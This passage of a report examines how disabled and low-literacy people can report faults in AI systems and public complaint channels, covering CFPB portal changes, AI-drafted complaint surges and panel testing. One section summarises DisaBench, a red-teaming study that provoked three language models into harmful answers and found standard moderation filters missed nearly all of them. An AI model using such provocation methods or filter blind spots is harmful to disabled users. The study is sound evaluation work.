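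Priest's result doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because Priest compared social styles, all written by AI, rather than comparing rough writing with polished writing. The result is more reassuring for groups than for individuals. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, so some people would win or lose because of trivial changes in wording.

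Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This removed about 90% of the gaps linked to education and social status in one of the three systems, but reversed two of the gaps in another. A company that wants to keep writing style from affecting decisions therefore has to test the rewriting step with its own system.

### More complaints and higher hurdles

Public bodies are receiving more complaints, and some attribute part of the increase to AI. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024, though housing reform and greater awareness of rights also contributed (Loc, 2026, *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*). A Welsh council has noticed more complaints about social services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints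 written by AI*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders linked a surge in demand for a government service to AI. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The cases can't establish how much of the demand AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and the strain so far has been moderate.

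Efforts to curb the surge could harm disabled people more than the surge itself. Schmitz and colleagues explain that fees, identity checks and limits on submissions are the quickest ways to reduce demand, but that they put off poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Governments had already added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). The bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the bureau also listed AI tools as a cause of the rise in credit report complaints, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

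Since February 2026, people have had to get past warning notices and agree to statements about their eligibility before complaining about any financial product, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). NerdWallet's *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)* reports that people now also need a mobile number and an email address to log in, have to verify their identity, and have to prove their relationship to anyone they file for.

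The CFPB says it is correcting flaws that have made its complaint system less effective. That aim is reasonable, because mass filings by credit repair firms can bury genuine complaints. But the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says the changes add needless friction and could discourage legitimate complaints, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). The man at Level 1 would have to read the warnings before reaching the form, and his neighbour would have to prove their relationship before filling it in for him.

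Hurdles can undo the benefit of AI help for weak writers. Suppose AI doubles the number of complaints from weak writers and raises the number from confident writers by 60%. An agency then adds identity checks that block half of the weak writers' complaints but only a tenth of the confident writers'. Weak writers now get no more complaints through than they did before AI, while confident writers get 44% more through.

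| | Confident writers | Weak writers | Weak writers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI help | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| With AI help | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| After the new checks | 144 | 20 | 12% |

The agency still receives more complaints than it did at the start, but it hears from no more weak writers, so they make up a smaller share of the total. The agency might conclude from the increase in complaints that access has improved.

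Outsiders may soon find it harder to study such effects. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their complaints because they are one-sided. Liang, Shin, Priest and their colleagues all relied on those accounts. The bureau could still publish how many people start a complaint and how many abandon it at each new check, which would reveal more about the effects of the checks than the accounts do.

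### Help from a person

A good adviser can tell a caller that an appeal exists, fill in the form, and recognise when a vague complaint about "the computer" is an appeal with a deadline. But no published trial appears to have measured how many more disabled people or people with low literacy challenge an AI system or an automated decision when they are offered this kind of help.

The existing evidence consists of cases such as Ledgerwood's, in which legal aid lawyers challenged Arkansas's home care formula, and that of the Slovak group that filed hate speech disputes in bulk. These cases show that skilled helpers can get results few people could get alone. But lawyers and campaign groups choose their cases, so the evidence doesn't show how much difference help makes on average.

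A public body could find out by adding an adviser's phone number to a random half of its refusal letters. It should then count the successful appeals among everyone who got each letter. The success rate among those who appealed could be misleading, as in this invented example:

| | Ordinary letter | Letter with adviser's number |
|---|---|---|
| People refused | 500 | 500 |
| People who appealed | 50 | 120 |
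| People who won | 35 | 60 |
| Success rate among those who appealed | 70% | 50% |

With the adviser's number, more people with uncertain cases appeal. This lowers the success rate, so an official who looked only at that rate would cancel the service, even though 25 more people get a wrong decision reversed.

The right kind of human help depends on the person. A deaf woman whose first language is a sign language can't use an ordinary phone line, and may find a written form hard because she is reading it in a second language. She needs a video interpreter or a form that accepts a signed recording. Microsoft's Disability Answer Desk could be a good place to measure such support. Microsoft could publish how many of the desk's calls concern an AI product's answers and how many lead to a repair, since a satisfaction score wouldn't show either.

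Rules about helpers also affect who can use these channels. The CFPB asks for proof of a relationship, and OpenAI may ask for proof of legal authority from someone who requests the removal of another person's data. Both have reason to worry about impostors, but for a low-risk report it might be enough for the person concerned to confirm by phone or in a short recording that the helper may act for them. This would be easy for a neighbour helping one person but tedious for a firm filing thousands of complaints.

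Replacing the human on a phone line with an AI agent can shut out the people the line is supposed to help. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which argues for building AI around disabled people's experience, cites research in which AI models failed to transcribe stuttered speech. The agent on OpenAI's phone line can't transfer callers to a person, so if it misunderstands a man who stutters, he can only repeat himself or hang up. Nobody appears to have published a test of that line with people who have speech disabilities, so its failure rate for them is unknown. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting callers reach a person after a second misunderstanding and by offering a text option for those who would rather not speak.

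### Asking disabled people directly

All these remedies depend on somebody deciding to complain. A company can also pay or invite disabled people to look for faults. The most detailed recent example is *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft team's test of how language models harm disabled people.

The team first tried to make several models fail. It also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people from various countries, recruited through a network for disabled employees. Between them, the participants had all the major types of disability. The team then held five more working sessions to turn the findings into a list of 12 harms in five groups. Disabled contributors could veto any harm that the people it would affect didn't recognise as meaningful.

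Their contributions took the list well beyond insults and bias. They added advice to hide one's disability, and answers that get worse once the user mentions a disability. They also described harms that hurt even a user who already knows not to trust the model, such as pity or health advice nobody asked for. The team then wrote 175 prompts in English:

| Group of harms | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
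| Harmful advice | Telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check an egg | 49 |
| Representational harms | Stereotypes, pity, or poorer answers for disabled users | 81 |
| Behaviour reinforcement | Listing every danger outdoors for someone afraid to leave home | 22 |
| Denial of human rights | Giving reasons why people with visual impairments shouldn't vote | 11 |
| Digital strain | Answers too long or messy for someone who has trouble processing text | 12 |

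Of these, 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were attempts to provoke harm. Workshop participants also supplied the methods for these attempts, such as writing as an employer instead of a disabled person.

Three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4) answered every prompt, giving 525 answers. Each answer was judged by two raters from a group of four with experience of disability. The two raters agreed on 382 answers and found 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth person settled the other 143, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate ranged from 16% for Phi-4 to 32% for Llama. Even ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time.

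Among standard filters, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful answers and a hate-speech detector flagged 2%. These tools look for abusive language, so the low rates are unsurprising, but a company that relied on the filters would believe its model was doing well.

Ordinary feedback would probably miss many of these harms as well. The person who is afraid to go out asked for a list of dangers and got one, so they have no obvious reason to press thumbs-down. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare their findings with users' reports, so we don't know how many of these harms users would report. They go too far in arguing that reports can't reveal damage that occurs the moment someone reads an answer. Someone can report a frightening answer the next day, which is too late for them but may protect others.

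The harm rates are uncertain. Raters agreed about pity barely more often than chance would predict, so a single percentage doesn't show how much they disagreed about what counts as harm. The person who settled disagreements was an expert in testing AI but had no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the case. The 23.6% figure may therefore be too low by disabled people's standards.

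That arrangement also illustrates a complaint by Tang and colleagues that AI developers often limit disabled people to supplying data or commenting afterwards, with little say in the main decisions. DisaBench gave disabled people much more say over the list of harms, but not over the disputed answers.

### Whom the panels miss

A panel is good at finding common problems and bad at finding rare ones. If a fault affects a certain share of users, and testers encounter it independently, then

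chance that at least one tester finds it = 1 − (1 − share affected)^(number of testers)

A panel of five screen reader users has a 67% chance of finding a fault that affects one in five screen reader users, but only a 5% chance of finding one that affects one in 100. Even a panel of 100 would miss the rarer fault more than a third of the time. A chatbot with a million users needs an open channel for reporting rare faults, as well as a panel.

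Under the same formula, a panel that includes no people with intellectual disabilities has zero chance of finding a problem that only they encounter, however many other disabled people take part.

DisaBench probably reached few people who can't read or who have a significant intellectual disability, because its workshops recruited through an employee network and few companies employ them. The four raters had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. They had to read hundreds of answers in English, which excludes anyone who reads with difficulty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the team had no direct experience of being deaf and relied on workshop participants and published research instead.

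A panel could include these people if the researchers changed the task. A tester might listen to an answer about a bus journey they know well, then say or point to what is wrong with it. A supporter they trust could help them understand the task, as long as the researchers recorded who gave each response. Sessions would take longer and cost more per person than an online survey. But these people are the least likely to send a report themselves, so the company should learn more from each session than from another survey of people who already use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

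### Simpler forms and spoken reports

Easy-read versions, which use short sentences and pictures, are meant mainly for people with intellectual disabilities. No published trial appears to have compared an AI company's usual reporting form with an easy-read or spoken one. The eBay prototype's clearer labels are promising, but only fluent readers tested them.

Such a trial could be small enough for any leading AI company to afford. Researchers could randomly assign adults who read at or below Level 1 to the ordinary form, a plain-language form or a spoken one, and compare how many of their reports let a reviewer identify a known error. If 40% of reports on the ordinary form did so and a better form raised this to 60%, a trial with about 95 people per form, or fewer than 300 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

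A spoken form could ask, one at a time, what the AI said, what was wrong with it, and whether anyone was hurt. The user should be able to replay each question and answer it by speaking, typing or pressing a picture.

Short, structured questions might also help with the flood of long complaints. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that structured forms make a surge less likely and less harmful, because staff can process the answers faster than free text. A form with three short questions could help both weak writers and overworked reviewers, whereas a fee or an identity check helps reviewers but makes it harder for weak writers to complain. The form should keep an optional space for anything else, or reviewers will miss unusual problems that the questions don't cover.

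### What a provider should test and publish

A provider could show that its channel works by testing each step with people who use screen readers, speech input or switches; deaf signers; people with speech or intellectual disabilities; weak readers; people who don't read at all; and second-language speakers. It would also need a comparison group of people with none of these barriers.

| Step | Test | Figure to publish for each group |
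|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Add harmless, known errors to consenting testers' answers | Share of errors noticed |
| Know about and find the channel | Ask testers to report an error without telling them where to go | Share who find the channel, and time taken |
| Operate it | Have testers use their own devices and assistive technology | Share who send a report and know that it went through |
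| Express the problem | Offer writing, speech, signing and a helper | Share who finish by each route |
| Be understood | Give the report to a reviewer who doesn't know the error | Share of errors identified correctly |
| Get a result | Follow the test reports through the ordinary process | Share answered, share fixed, and time taken |

The provider should publish the number of testers as well as percentages. If 16 of 20 blind testers succeed, the success rate in the test is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The provider should also repeat the tests after a major redesign, because a menu that worked last year may now switch on the microphone instead.

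The provider should also publish how many real users open the reporting form and how many finish it, by language and device. A sudden drop on one device would reveal a broken form even if nobody managed to complain about it. The test results should include a row for any group the provider didn't test, with the number of testers given as zero.
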